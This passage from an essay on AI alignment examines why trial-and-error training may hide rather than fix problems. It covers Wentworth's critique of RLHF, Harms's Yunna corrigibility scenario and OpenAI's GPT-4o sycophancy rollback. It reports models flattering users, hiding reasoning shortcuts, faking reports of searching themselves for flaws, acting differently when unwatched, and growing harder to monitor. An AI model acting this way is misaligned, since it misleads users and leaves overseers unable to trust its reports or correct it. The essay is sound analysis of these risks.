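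He imagines a software executive who rewards programmers when fewer error messages appear on the company's dashboard. The programmers soon stop writing code that reports errors. The software still fails, but silently, and customers eventually end up worse off. Nobody has to intend this, because the executive is rewarding any habit that reduces the number of messages.

Wentworth believes that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the main ways of training language models, has the same effect. People judge a model's answers, and training makes the answers they like more common. This reduces mistakes that are easy to see, but an answer containing a mistake that people regularly overlook can still score well, so training leaves that mistake alone or even encourages it. Developers who continue until they see no more problems may end up with a model that still has the problems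 they can't see. Google's accidental penalty on a model's reasoning looks like a small example, since it reduced talk of shortcuts and left more of them unmentioned.

Developers can also miss a problem because they don't know what to look for. Suppose somebody asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that fits in a garage. The generator works perfectly in every test, and its owner publishes the plans. But it can easily be turned into a bomb, which nobody thought to ask about. More tests of how well it generates power wouldn't have revealed the danger.

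Wentworth uses a story to argue that people can rely on another AI to tell them which questions to ask only if they already know which AI to trust. A medieval lord watches an enemy mix a strange black powder. One AI warns him that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the mixing is a ceremony that lets the enemy see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge between them, and he can test the warning only by following a recipe he doesn't understand and mixing explosives at home.

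Some harms appear too slowly for a short laboratory test to reveal them. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm to people became clear only after decades of large-scale use.

Finally, Wentworth borrows an example from Christiano, who is otherwise much more hopeful about experiments. Someone can learn by trial and error which speeches persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help him decide whether voting for her would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether that help has worked. Alignment may be more like helping Bob decide than persuading him.

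One commenter objected that Wentworth treats iterative design as something that either works or doesn't. The commenter argued that RLHF corrects some problems and hides others, and that this partial progress could be enough if survival doesn't require developers to solve the whole problem. Wentworth replied that this was unlikely to matter, because companies will fix the visible problems anyway when customers complain. He thought extra work on RLHF would change the outcome only in the rare case where ordinary commercial pressure is almost enough.

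The objection is right that hiding some problems doesn't cancel the benefit of fixing others. But a hidden problem is worse than a visible one of the same size. Suppose a model has 100 faults, and training corrects 60 and hides 40. The model is better than it was, but its developers see no faults. If they have another way to detect the remaining 40, they will keep working on them; otherwise they will probably release the model.

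Another commenter suggested that a form of repeated death defends society against hidden problems, because organisations can die without taking their members with them. A company that hides its problems for long enough goes bankrupt, a government loses an election, and their members move on to healthier organisations. Wentworth's essay contains a possible reply, which is that organisations have always hidden problems, and humanity is still here because twentieth-century technology made it hard to wipe everyone out.

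In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms (2025) imagines an AI called Yunna with about the abilities of a thousand very clever people. Its developers have trained it to be corrigible but haven't fully succeeded. They are extremely cautious. They read its reasoning in ordinary language, study its internal workings, and set traps to see how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching. Harms asks whether they could make it truly corrigible one correction at a time.

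Harms thinks the developers would probably fail. He puts the chance of disaster at 25% from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception or hidden problems, and 70% from confusion about what corrigibility is. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. If the three dangers tended to occur together, it could be as high as 30%. Harms presents his estimates as tentative. He considers the attempt reckless, but he disagrees with Wentworth's view that it is certain to fail, because an imperfectly corrigible AI would help its developers look for its flaws.

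Wentworth answered that the training can't ensure this, because it rewards Yunna for saying things that sound like the result of searching its own mind for flaws. Actually searching might be harder than making up a convincing report, and the developers would have trouble telling the two apart. Harms compared the problem to teaching algebra. A pupil who gets the right answers might be cheating or might have memorised a few tricks, but a teacher who sets harder problems, leaves the room and asks for explanations will eventually have good reason to believe the pupil understands. Wentworth was not persuaded because, in his experience, people who measure something easy in place of something hard are usually wrong about how the two are related, so the measurement may not even move their beliefs in the right direction.

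Harms has a stronger case about evidence in general, since passing a test that a bad model might fail is some evidence that a model is good. The algebra comparison fails when the pupil knows more than the teacher and has a reason to cheat. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading AI models are becoming harder to monitor, so developers may also be getting worse at detecting cheating.

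### Learning by releasing

AI companies rely on trial and error, and some defend it as a safety policy. OpenAI, which calls its policy of releasing successive systems "iterative deployment", explained its reasons in March 2025. It had once expected human-level AI to arrive in a single leap, which people could prepare for only by practising on weak systems as if they were dangerous. It had since come to expect a series of steadily more capable systems, and thought people could learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

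This is Wildavsky's strategy of sampling the unknown in small doses, and it depends on the doses staying small and on having enough time to respond. A commenter on Wentworth's essay noted that even if progress is gradual, developers get only a limited number of attempts before an error becomes irreversible, and that the problem keeps changing between attempts.

An incident in April 2025 shows the policy at its best and also some of its limits. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were using, and the new version flattered people and agreed with bad ideas. Users complained, and within days OpenAI restored the earlier version.

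According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another part of the training that kept flattery in check. The model had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. It later said it would add such tests and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics were good.

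Much as Wentworth had described, people's approval rewarded a fault that pleased them. Trial and error worked anyway, because the fault was obvious once millions of people were using the model, the company still had the old version, and GPT-4o could not prevent the change. The same reward would also have encouraged slightly milder flattery, which might not have attracted any complaints.

Google has learned from its own mistake. In October 2026 it cited the accidental penalty on its model's reasoning as an example of why it doesn't penalise its models' reasoning. User complaints wouldn't have revealed the problem. Google found it because it could detect shortcuts without relying on the model to report them.
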